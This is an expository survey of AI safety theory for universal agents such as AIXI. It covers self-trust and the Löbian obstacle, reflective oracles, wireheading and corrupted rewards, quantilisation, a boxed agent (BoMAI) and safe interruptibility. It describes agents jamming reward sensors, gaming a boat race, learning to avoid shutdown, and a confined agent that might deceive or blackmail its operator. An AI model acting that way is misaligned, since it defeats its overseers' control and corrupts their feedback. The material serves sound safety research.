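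Orseau told Muehlhauser that even a dualist agent can predict that a falling anvil will destroy its sensors and limbs, after which it can neither observe nor act. He considered the traditional dualist framework fairly safe as long as nothing can alter the agent's brain. He thought this would be a poor assumption for advanced AI, whose code is easier to tamper with than a human brain and would probably face a huge number of attacks.

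### When the agent chooses its own successor

An embedded agent's thinking affects its environment, so when it calculates the consequences of its actions, it must also account for the effects of the calculation itself. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by ranking whole programs from outside. But a self-improving agent must choose its next program from inside. Fallenstein and Soares of MIRI took up this problem in 2014 in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. They adapted the model to an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment and must convince itself that they will behave well.

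Their agent has a safe default policy, such as doing nothing. A component that it does not fully trust suggests other actions, and each suggestion must include a formal proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and acts on the suggestion only if the proof is valid. Replacing itself with a new version counts as an action like any other.

Suppose the agent wants to install a successor that works the same way. It doesn't know what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will depart from its default only after proving that the departure is no worse. To approve the successor, the agent must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, this requires the axioms to prove their own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any sufficiently strong consistent theory. The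 agent therefore has to reject even an obviously safe successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle, after Martin Löb, whose theorem strengthens Gödel's result.

The obvious remedy, adding an axiom that the agent can trust any successor that uses the same axioms, makes the theory inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button at some point but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it leaves the button alone now, its next version will either press it or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent can safely do nothing. Every later version reasons in the same way, so the button is never pressed.

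One partial solution uses a series of theories, each strong enough to prove that the one below it can be trusted. An agent that starts seven levels above the weakest theory can approve a successor one level down, but after seven rewrites it reaches the weakest theory and has to stop. A more promising solution uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next can be trusted only about a restricted class of statements, such as "up to a given time, the AI does not destroy the world". An agent using these theories can justify rewriting itself indefinitely.

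These results are about agents that rely on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares agree that this is unrealistic for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect similar problems elsewhere because a system that used probabilities instead of proofs had almost the same paradox. Their model still needs a fixed rule for turning observations into actions. It represents damage to the agent by a single probability that the boundary between agent and environment will break down, and it assigns a fixed expected utility to what follows.

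### An AIXI inside the world

Soares also devised a simulated game to show what goes wrong when an approximation of AIXI is built inside a world. A robot carrying cargo worth $1 meets a trader with cargo worth $100. The trader inspects the first eight registers of the robot's memory and swaps only if it finds a program there that is certain to hand over the $1 cargo. A short hand-written program can make the trade, but a robot running AIXI*tl* never can, however long it trains, because AIXI*tl* controls only the register that holds its output.

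In a second game, the other player measures the robot's heat instead of reading its code. The robot could cheat, but only after a long calculation that would warm its hardware, so a cautious partner refuses to cooperate with a warm robot. Each player gets 2 if they cooperate and 1 if the partner refuses. AIXI*tl* runs through a vast number of programs before every move, so it is always warm and gets 1.

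A designer could connect AIXI*tl*'s output to its own program memory, but after one step the program might no longer be AIXI*tl*, in which case the theorems about AIXI*tl* would no longer apply. The designer could instead keep AIXI*tl* in a protected backup, let it write a temporary program, and restore AIXI*tl* afterwards. This might win the trading game, but AIXI*tl* would not understand that its survival depended on the backup, so it would have no reason to protect the backup.

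### Agents that have to predict each other

Other researchers leave the agent's code intact and study whether the agent can form correct beliefs about a world that contains agents like itself. This requires a grain of truth, meaning that the agent gives the true environment a positive probability from the start. Its predictions then converge to the truth for the actions it takes. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that in a repeated game, players with a grain of truth approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

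AIXI has no grain of truth about another AIXI, because none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains one. Adding the missing hypothesis by hand doesn't solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why with an example of two players. Each player has a list of policies that the other might use, and works out the best reply. If the first player's best reply is missing from the second player's list, the second player can add it. But this changes the second player's beliefs and may change its own best reply, which may now be missing from the first player's list. A solution needs a list that already contains the best replies of players who use it.

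Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to build one in 2015. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Their reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. It can be asked whether such a program outputs 1 with a probability above some number *q*. It answers yes if the probability is higher than *q*, answers no if it is lower, and may answer at random if the two are equal.

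The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

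Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used such oracles in 2016 to solve the grain of truth problem. Their version of AIXI considers every environment that a program with access to the oracle can produce, including those that contain other agents of the same kind. They also proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has settled.

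Wyeth and Hutter call this reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, partly because its behavior is easier to approximate than the original AIXI's. They think its main weakness is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would handle improving itself. It is also still a dualist agent, since its hypotheses describe other agents but not the agent itself.

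### An agent that predicts itself

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies that it might be following and updates the weights by watching what it does. In place of AIXI's long chain of planning, it looks only one step ahead. It picks the action that would be best if it afterwards behaved as it predicts it will:

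$$
\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a\,Q_{\xi^{\zeta}}(h,a)
$$

Here *h* is the history, ξ is the mixture of environments, ζ is the mixture of policies, and *Q* is the value of taking action *a* now and then following ζ. Each choice improves slightly on what the agent predicted. The agent then learns to expect these improvements, so its next choice improves on a better prediction. Under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI ends up behaving like AIXI.

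One of these assumptions is that the agent has a grain of truth about itself, meaning that its mixture includes its own policy. Catt and colleagues did not show how to satisfy this assumption. Meulemans and colleagues did, using reflective oracles, as did Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor in the same year. But Meulemans and colleagues also proved that a grain of truth does not guarantee that an agent will learn to act as well as its own beliefs allow. For some reference machine and some computable environment, an agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead never learns to do so. This result disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that such failures would occur only with exotic sets of hypotheses.

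The proof uses the dogmatic priors of Leike and Hutter, but a simpler case shows how planning too few steps ahead can trap an agent. Suppose a large reward lies behind two doors, and opening the first carries a small penalty. If the agent predicts that it would not open the second door, it expects only the penalty from opening the first. So it stays where it is, and its behavior confirms the prediction. Planning two steps ahead would solve this case, but not one with three doors.

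### One failure and one repair

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself and the environment in separate mixtures, so it doesn't treat itself as part of the world either. The most direct way for an agent to do so is to use a single program to explain both itself and its environment. Researchers generally assumed that AIXI would fail as an embedded agent, but Wyeth (2025) wrote in a forum post about his paper with Hutter that he could not find a solid formal proof of this.

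Joint AIXI, the agent that Wyeth and Hutter study, treats its entire history of actions and percepts as one sequence that some program outputs. It judges hypotheses by how well they predict both its actions and its percepts, whereas AIXI judges them only by the percepts.

They test it in about the simplest environment possible. The agent chooses 0 or 1, receives that number as its reward, and observes nothing else. Ordinary AIXI learns this easily. The hypothesis "the reward equals the action" is always correct, so the total probability AIXI gives to the rewards it has seen can't fall below that hypothesis's prior weight. If the weight is 1/1,000, the total stays at or above 1/1,000 even after a million cycles.

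For joint AIXI, some sequence of actions makes the corresponding total fall to zero. Along that sequence, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident, because its probability for the correct next reward keeps dropping below some fixed number less than 1. If it gave the correct reward a probability of 0.9 on 100 occasions, those predictions alone would reduce the total to about 0.00003.

The repair is to rescale the predictions. Like AIXI's, joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, and normalisation divides each of them by their sum:

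$$
\hat\xi(x\mid h)=\frac{\xi(x\mid h)}{\sum_{x'}\xi(x'\mid h)}
$$

Suppose joint AIXI assigns a probability of 0.60 to the correct reward and 0.01 to the wrong one, leaving 0.39 unassigned. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum, 0.61, which raises the probability of the correct reward to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the interaction never ends, the normalised probability of the correct percept approaches 1 in any computable deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes.

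This includes the environment that copies the action, so the original failure came from the missing probability and can't have come from a lasting belief in the wrong reward. Under Martin and colleagues' interpretation of missing probability, joint AIXI kept assigning a substantial probability to its own death.

Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in reasonable environments, because no program could produce the action sequence that causes the failure, and the agent might never choose it. They also doubt that normalisation works when the environment is random, but that question is open.

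### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues, most of them in Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, combine joint prediction with a grain of truth. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent uses its own choices as evidence about which universe it is in, and therefore about other agents that may resemble it.

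This changes how it plays the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose also that the agent believes there is a 90% chance that its opponent will make the same choice. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5, or 1.4, so it cooperates. An agent that treated the opponent's choice as independent of its own would defect, because defecting gets it more points whatever the opponent does.

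Philosophers call the first way of reasoning evidential decision theory and the second causal decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential kind partly because it allows more cooperation, and partly because current AI models also predict what follows an action without separating cause from correlation. Evidential reasoning requires an agent to give every action a probability above zero, because it can't work out what taking an action would be evidence for if that action has no chance of happening. They call this requirement a grain of uncertainty.

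The universal prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, which leads the agent to expect other agents to be like itself. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent, two unrelated agents take about 2,000 bits, but two copies take only slightly more than 1,000. A universe with two copies therefore has far more weight than any particular universe with two unrelated agents of that length. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the prior links beliefs about the agent to beliefs about its environment, whichever reference machine defines the prior. This makes the result less arbitrary than many others about AIXI, but it does not show that the agent will judge correctly how similar a given opponent is to itself.

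They use reflective oracles for the grain of truth and also develop an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which can consistently predict universes in which agents use the predictor itself. Agents based on it can only approximate the best plan, but if they plan further ahead and more accurately over time, each eventually acts almost as well as possible according to its beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes, so the agents may not reach the outcome that would be best if they knew the truth.

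### Can the environment rewrite this agent?

The framework covers agents that predict one another and affect one another only through actions and percepts. In an appendix, Meulemans and colleagues write that they do not consider the possibility that the agent or the environment modifies the agent's policy.

Consider a robot whose memory may be corrupted by a power surge. Its hypotheses can include a universe in which its actions become erratic after a surge, so it could learn to predict the change. But when it works out its best response, it replaces its prediction of its own actions with the policy it is evaluating:

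$$
\rho^{\pi}(h)=\prod_{k}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\;\rho(e_k\mid h_{<k}\,a_k)
$$

Here *h*<sub><*k*</sub> is the history before step *k*, *a<sub>k</sub>* and *e<sub>k</sub>* are the action and percept at that step, and ρ is the agent's mixture of universes. The policy π chooses every action in the product, including those after the surge, so the robot plans as if its policy could not be damaged. Orseau and Ring had set out to remove this assumption. A version that plans only a few steps and then relies on its prediction of its own behavior might allow for the damage, but Meulemans and colleagues do not study that case.

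In Orseau and Ring's equation, the surge is one of the ways ρ can change the robot's memory, so it lowers the value of any initial program that doesn't guard against it. But they give no method for finding one that guards against it.

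## How did Everitt and Hutter try to remove the incentive to wirehead?

In 2016, Everitt and Hutter asked how to stop an agent from tampering with the sensor that reports its reward. This problem was narrower than defining a fully embedded agent, and they left changes to the agent's program to a companion paper. A reward-seeking agent is easy to direct, because people give it reward when they are satisfied, but it has an incentive to wirehead. Hibbard's model-based agent lacks this incentive, but someone has to write its utility function in advance. Everitt and Hutter wanted an agent that learns from reward but has no incentive to falsify it.

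### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter call their proposal value reinforcement learning. A principal, such as a chess judge, has a utility function that the agent doesn't know. The agent takes one action, which leads to a state of the world. The principal looks at that state and issues an inner reward equal to the state's utility. The agent receives only an observed reward, which may differ from the inner reward if the action has interfered with the sensor. For example, a sensor stuck at 1 would turn the judge's −1 for a lost game into a 1.

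The agent has two sets of beliefs. *B* describes what will happen: *B*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the sensor will then report reward *r*. *C* describes what the principal wants, and *C*(*u*) is the probability that *u* is the true utility function. *C* also implies a prediction about reward,

$$
C(r\mid s)=\sum_{u\,:\,u(s)=r}C(u),
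$$

which is the probability that the principal values state *s* at *r*. So *B* predicts what the sensor will report, and *C* predicts what an honest sensor would report.

When the agent observes a reward, it eliminates every utility function that would have given the state a different value, and rescales the probabilities of the others. It values an action by the utility it expects to assign to the result after this update:

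$$
V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{u}u(s)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)
$$

Treating reward as evidence does not by itself remove the incentive to wirehead. If the agent observes a reward of 1, it rules out every utility function that does not give the state a utility of 1, so its expected utility is also 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of every action therefore equals its expected observed reward. The agent then makes the same choices as a reward-seeking one and wireheads just as readily.

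### The constraint and the proof

The further rule limits which actions the agent may take. An action is consistency preserving if *B* and *C* make the same prediction about reward in every state that might follow:

$$
B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every reward } r \text{ and every } s \text{ with } B(s\mid a)>0
$$

If an action would jam the sensor at 1, *B* predicts a reward of 1 with certainty. *C* gives that reward a lower probability unless every candidate utility function values the resulting state at 1. A mismatch rules out the action. The rule requires only that the agent can compare two of its own probabilities, so the designer doesn't have to list the ways it could tamper with its sensor or inspect its internal states for signs of tampering.

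The proof that the incentive disappears takes one line. For any state that a permitted action might lead to, the probability that the agent expects to give *u* after seeing the reward is

$$
\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,[u(s)=r]}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u)
$$

The bracket is 1 if *u* gives the state the value *r* and 0 otherwise. The constraint allows *C*(*r* | *s*) to replace *B*(*r* | *s*), and the two copies of *C*(*r* | *s*) then cancel. Because *u* gives each state exactly one value, exactly one term of the sum survives, and it equals *C*(*u*). The value of a permitted action is therefore

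$$
V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)
$$

The observed reward no longer appears in this formula, so the agent can't gain by changing that reward, though it can still learn from it. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Tampering with the sensor is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

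### Losing at chess on purpose

In one of their examples, a chess agent can reach either a neutral position or a lost one, and it can set its sensor however it likes. The agent considers two utility functions. Both assign 0 to the neutral position, but the true one assigns −1 to a loss and the other assigns 1. The agent gives the true function a probability of 2/3.

| Action | Value without the constraint | Does the constraint allow it? |
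|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | Yes |
| Lost position, honest sensor | −1/3 | Yes |
| Lost position, sensor stuck at 1 | 1 | No |

Without the constraint, the agent loses the game and jams its sensor. A reward of 1 in a lost position fits only the second utility function, so the agent expects to become certain that its principal wanted it to lose. With the constraint, it can't take this action, because the probability of a reward of 1 is 1 under *B* but only 1/3 under *C*. The agent then prefers the neutral position.

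The constraint allows some tampering. In the neutral position both utility functions predict a reward of 0, so the agent may fix its sensor at 0. Everitt and Hutter write that this change and another that swaps 1 and −1 also preserve consistency in the lost position, but by their own definition neither does. After a swap, for example, *B* would give a reward of 1 a probability of 2/3 there, while *C* gives it 1/3. The error does not affect the theorem, which is about the agent's incentive and does not claim that every permitted action leaves the sensor intact.

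They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensor settings: honest, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions. The reward-seeking agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most parameter settings, the constraint limited the other agent to states with an honest sensor. Both agents knew from the start what each sensor setting did, so the simulation confirms the calculation but does not test whether an agent could learn to recognise a broken sensor.

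### What the theorem needs

The designer has to supply a prior *C* that agrees with *B* whenever the sensor is honest. Everitt and Hutter suggest inferring *C* from a few states in which the designer is sure the sensor is honest. In the chess example, one lost position with an honest sensor is enough. If the agent expects a reward of −1 there with probability 2/3, *C* must give the first utility function a probability of 2/3. The neutral position doesn't help, because both functions give the same reward there. In the simulation, two well-chosen states were enough to recover the probabilities of all ten functions. The method works for a finite list of utility functions. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to extend it to an infinite one, and what to do if no prior fits exactly.

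The constraint is also strict, because it covers every state with a nonzero probability. Suppose each action carries a one-in-a-million chance that the sensor will jam at 1 by accident. *B* and *C* would disagree about the jammed state, so no action would be permitted. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one action qualifies, and they list a looser condition as an open question. The strictness matters especially for a universal agent, which gives some probability to almost anything a program could produce.

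Some utility functions might favour tampering. For example, a function could set utility equal to the reward the sensor reports, and no reward the agent observes could be evidence against it. Everitt and Hutter hope that such functions will start with too little probability to influence the agent's choices, but they do not prove this.

The theorem also covers only one action followed by one reward. In a longer interaction, an agent that maximised the simplified formula directly and updated *C* after each reward would keep changing its goal. Like the realistic agent in the companion paper, it would therefore have a reason to remove its ability to learn. Everitt and Hutter designed their agent to value its future beliefs partly to avoid this problem, but they did not extend the proof to longer interactions.

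Finally, they assume that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. They dropped this assumption in their next paper on the subject, written with three researchers at DeepMind.

### When the reward is wrong to begin with

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) treat wireheading as one of several ways in which an agent's reward can be wrong. (Hutter is credited as fourth author only in a footnote in the conference version.) In two of their examples, the agent doesn't need to understand its reward channel to end up with the wrong behavior. In one, an agent that OpenAI researchers trained on a boat-racing game found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned it a high score while it lost every race. In the other, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower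 short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

They model these cases with a Markov decision process, a standard description of a world with a finite set of states in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent always knows which state it is in. This is a much simpler setting than AIXI's, in which the next percept may depend on the whole history. Each state *s* has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function κ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

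$$
\hat R(s)=\kappa_s\bigl(\dot R(s)\bigr)
$$

In most states the observed reward equals the true reward. In the shower, κ turns any true reward into an observed reward of 1. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew everything about the environment from the start. They take the worst case over all the environments the agent might be in.

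### Why no agent can solve the general problem

If the true reward function and the corruption function could be anything, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about search and optimisation.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which every true reward *x* becomes 1 − *x* and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its total true rewards in the two environments over *t* steps therefore add up to *t*.

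Suppose the robot can either shower or bake cakes. In one environment only showering has true value, and in another only baking does. If the robot spends 70 of 100 steps in the shower, it earns 70 in the first environment and 30 in the second, so its worst-case regret is 70. Dividing its time equally would reduce this to 50. No policy can do better, and the worst policies have a regret of 100.

This result is weak in one respect, because it allows observed rewards to have no connection with true ones. Everitt and colleagues therefore add assumptions that make the problem much easier. They assume that at most *q* states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common enough that at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

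Even so, a reward-seeking agent can do almost as badly as possible, and so can an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one. Suppose there are ten states, of which two may be corrupt. The second agent has visited them all and concluded that state 6 is probably the best. In another environment with the same observations, state 6 is really the worst, and the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. The agent cannot find this out, so it stays in state 6 and loses 0.9 per step. In general, the loss with *n* such states is 1 − 1/*n*.

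This is consistent with the theorem about value reinforcement learning, which shows that an agent has no incentive to break an accurate sensor. The later result shows that an agent with no incentive to deceive itself can still be mistaken about a sensor that was inaccurate from the start.

### Checking one state's reward from another

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns a state's reward only by visiting it. If the reward signal in that state is corrupted and falsely high, nothing the agent observes elsewhere can correct it. Everitt and colleagues proposed decoupled feedback, which lets the agent receive information in one state about the reward of another.

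They illustrate it with two states, at most one of which is corrupt, that each have a true reward of 0 or 1. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Both observations might be correct, but the true rewards could also be 0 and 0 if the second state is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if the first is. Now suppose the agent can learn about both rewards from either state, and it observes "0 and 1" each time. Any other pair of true rewards would require both states to be corrupt, so the agent knows that the true rewards are 0 and 1.

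They prove that an agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states. With two corrupt states, for instance, five reports are enough, because at least three must be correct. The average regret of an agent that treats reward as evidence then approaches zero. In the proof, the agent collects these reports by walking randomly, and the bound on the time required is nearly 10<sup>17</sup> steps for a five-by-five grid with five actions. A sensible agent should need far fewer.

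Everitt and colleagues then consider where such information might come from:

- Stories about human life can describe almost any situation, and an agent can hear them in many places.
- A person can carefully evaluate situations for the agent while it is in a laboratory with reliable sensors.
- A person's actions also reveal preferences, but mainly about states that are close to the current one.

Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that learns from human actions can still wirehead, although some researchers had argued that it is immune because it treats those actions only as evidence. Their example has two states, and in one of them a faulty sensor always shows the human trying to stay there. This could mean that the sensor is faulty or that the human prefers that state, and both explanations predict the same movements between the states. If the agent assigns a fault the lower probability,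 it will stay in that state forever, although the human prefers the other one. The example takes more effort to construct than the equivalent for a reward-seeking agent, so they think agents that learn from human actions may be less vulnerable.

Decoupled feedback helps only if the errors depend on where the agent is. If a person mistakenly believes that robots should spend all day in the shower, the agent will get the same wrong answer in every room, and a majority vote won't correct it.

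### Choosing at random among good states

When an agent has only its reward to learn from, Everitt and colleagues use quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI had proposed in 2016. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there, rather than going to the state with the highest observed reward.

Let *N* be the number of states that reach this threshold. At worst, *q* of them are corrupt and have a true reward of 0, and the rest have a true reward of δ. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least

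$$
\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{N}\right)
$$

A higher threshold leaves better honest states but fewer of them, so corrupt states make up a larger share of those that remain. If good states are as common as Everitt and colleagues assume, setting the threshold δ to 1 − √(*q*/*n*) gives the best guarantee, where *q* of the *n* states are corrupt. When 2 of 2,000 states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97, at least 63 states reach it, and the agent's regret is at most about 0.06 per step. An agent that always chose the state that looked best could have a regret of almost 1.

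Randomness helps only because corrupt states, rather than being scattered by chance, tend to be the ones a maximiser prefers, as the shower and the lagoon were.

The kind of randomness matters too. Many learning algorithms explore by occasionally taking a random action. If one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt one, a random action will nearly always lead to the corrupt state. A quantilising agent chooses randomly between the two states rather than among the 100 actions, so it has an even chance of picking the good one.

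The method is harder to apply where an agent can't stay in one place. Everitt and colleagues define a version that chooses between whole policies that get their rewards from different states, but it has to evaluate every fixed policy first. With 25 states and five actions, there are about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> fixed policies, not counting those that act randomly. Everitt and colleagues say the definition is for theoretical purposes only.

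### The grid experiments

They tested the simpler version in Aslanides's AIXIjs software, on a grid with 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. They compared quantilising agents with two forms of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The ordinary form took a random action 10% of the time, and the softmax form chose actions with a higher estimated value more often. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward per step, and the last row shows what an agent would get if it were equally likely to settle on any goal tile or the corrupt one.

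| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The Q-learning agent had a high observed reward in every version, about 0.92 per step, but it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile.

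The quantilising agents did much better on average, but their results varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations between 0.18 and 0.45. Such variation is expected from an agent that settles on a single tile, since it loses almost everything if the choice is unlucky. With two or four goal tiles, the averages are close to those of an even choice. With one goal tile they are lower, especially at δ = 0.8, where the agent did barely better than softmax Q-learning.

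That is the formula's recommended threshold for one corrupt tile in 25, and it would guarantee a true reward of at least 0.64 under the theorem's assumptions. But most tiles on this grid give only 0.1, so good states are much rarer than the theorem requires. The experiment shows how much quantilisation depends on having many good alternatives.

Another limit of the model for studying wireheading is its assumption that the corruption function never changes. An agent can enter a state where its reward is wrong, but it can't corrupt the reward in other states. Everitt and colleagues list two open problems: agents that build delusion boxes around themselves, and agents that are mistaken about which state they are in.

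### Confining the agent instead

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, let the agent maximise its reward but limit the reward it can gain by influencing the outside world. Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in rewards. It plans only for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards to 0, so by the time BoMAI could influence the outside world, it has no reward left to gain. A human mentor sometimes chooses the actions for a whole episode, but does so less and less often. BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, if it gave the true environment and the mentor's policy a positive probability from the start.

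The agent might still believe that its reward is whatever the computer's memory will contain later, after someone outside has altered it. This hypothesis fits the evidence as well as the correct one if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. Cohen and colleagues therefore use a prior that penalises hypotheses for the memory they need during an episode. If each extra unit of memory halves a hypothesis's weight, one that needs 20 more units to keep track of the outside world starts with about a millionth of the weight it would otherwise have. They prove that with a severe enough penalty, the agent will probably abandon such hypotheses permanently at some point.

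The proof assumes that an accurate hypothesis always needs more memory if it includes the effects of the agent's actions on the outside world. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues compared ten programs that had learned to play simple simulated games, and found that those for larger environments tended to use larger networks, though they do not claim that this settles the matter. They have only informal arguments about what the agent would do before it reached the safe stage. No computer could run the agent. Inside the room, it would also have an incentive to convince the operator of its answers, whether or not they are correct, and it might try blackmail.

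### What each proposal asks of the designer

| Proposal | What the designer must provide | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Value reinforcement learning | A prior over utility functions that matches the agent's reward predictions wherever the sensor is honest | The sensor fails by accident, or no action meets the constraint |
| Decoupled feedback | Reports on every state from a safe place, or from more than twice as many places as can be corrupt | The reports contain the same error everywhere |
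| Quantilisation | A threshold, and an environment with many more good states than corrupt ones | The agent happens to choose a corrupt state |
| Boxed agent | A sealed room, an operator, a mentor and a large enough memory penalty | The agent deceives the operator, or is dangerous before it has learned enough |

Each of these proposals requires some knowledge of how the reward can fail, though none requires the designer to write down the true utility function. Value reinforcement learning needs the most precise knowledge, since its two sets of beliefs must match exactly. Quantilisation needs the least information about any particular state, but its guarantee depends on a limit on the number of corrupt states. A designer who doesn't know which states are corrupt may not know how many there are.

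The boxed agent replaces some of this knowledge with engineering. Cohen and colleagues propose a glass room inside two concrete ones, separated by near-vacuums, with explosives that would destroy everything if air leaked in. They think a government or a large company could afford it. Decoupled feedback looks more practical, because people can already judge situations that an agent is not in. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining several sources of such feedback, as children learn from pleasure and pain, watching other people, stories and their parents' advice.

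## How was safe interruption defined for universal agents?

Everitt and colleagues studied agents whose reward is wrong. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, published a year earlier in 2016, Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the reward is correct and studied another source of error, the people who interrupt an agent while it is learning. Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

### A robot that learns to avoid the rain

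Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns a reward of 1, while sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing for that trip. The average reward for an outdoor job falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, although the person only wanted to keep it dry.

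Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training data is also likely to introduce a bias. For example, if people stopped the robot only when a job was going badly, the remaining data would make the job look better than it is. They propose instead that an interruption should temporarily change the agent's behavior and leave its observations alone, so that the robot would drive itself indoors as if it had decided to.

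An interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function *I* determines whether to interrupt the agent after a given history. For a red button, it is 1 while someone is pressing the button and 0 otherwise. The interruption policy π<sup>INT</sup> chooses the agent's actions during an interruption, such as backing away from a cliff. The number θ<sub>t</sub> limits how likely the agent is to obey at step *t*. If π is the agent's own policy, it chooses action *a* after history *h* with probability

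$$
\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a\mid h)=\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a\mid h)+\bigl(1-\theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid h)
$$

If someone is pressing the button and θ<sub>t</sub> is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability 0.9 and its own policy with probability 0.1. All three parts belong to the agent's design, so θ<sub>t</sub> is not the chance that someone presses the button.

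An agent that always obeyed interruptions might never learn its task. If people called the robot in every time it rained, it would never find out what reward it could get in the rain. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ<sub>t</sub>, the probability that the agent obeys an interruption, start below 1 and rise towards it. In one of their schedules, on the agent's *n*th visit to a state, it explores with probability *c*/√*n* and ignores an interruption with probability *c*′/√*n*. The chance that it does both is *cc*′/*n*. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so the agent keeps trying every action in that state. With *c*′ = 1, it obeys 90% of the time by the 100th visit and 99% by the 10,000th. A smaller *c*′ makes it more obedient from the start but slows its exploration.

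### The definition

Take the history of an agent that people have been interrupting, and suppose the interruptions now stop. The agent could continue with its own policy π, or with the best possible policy for the true environment μ. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some schedule of θ<sub>t</sub> that rises to 1 makes the difference in value disappear over time:

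$$
\lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\bigr]=0
$$

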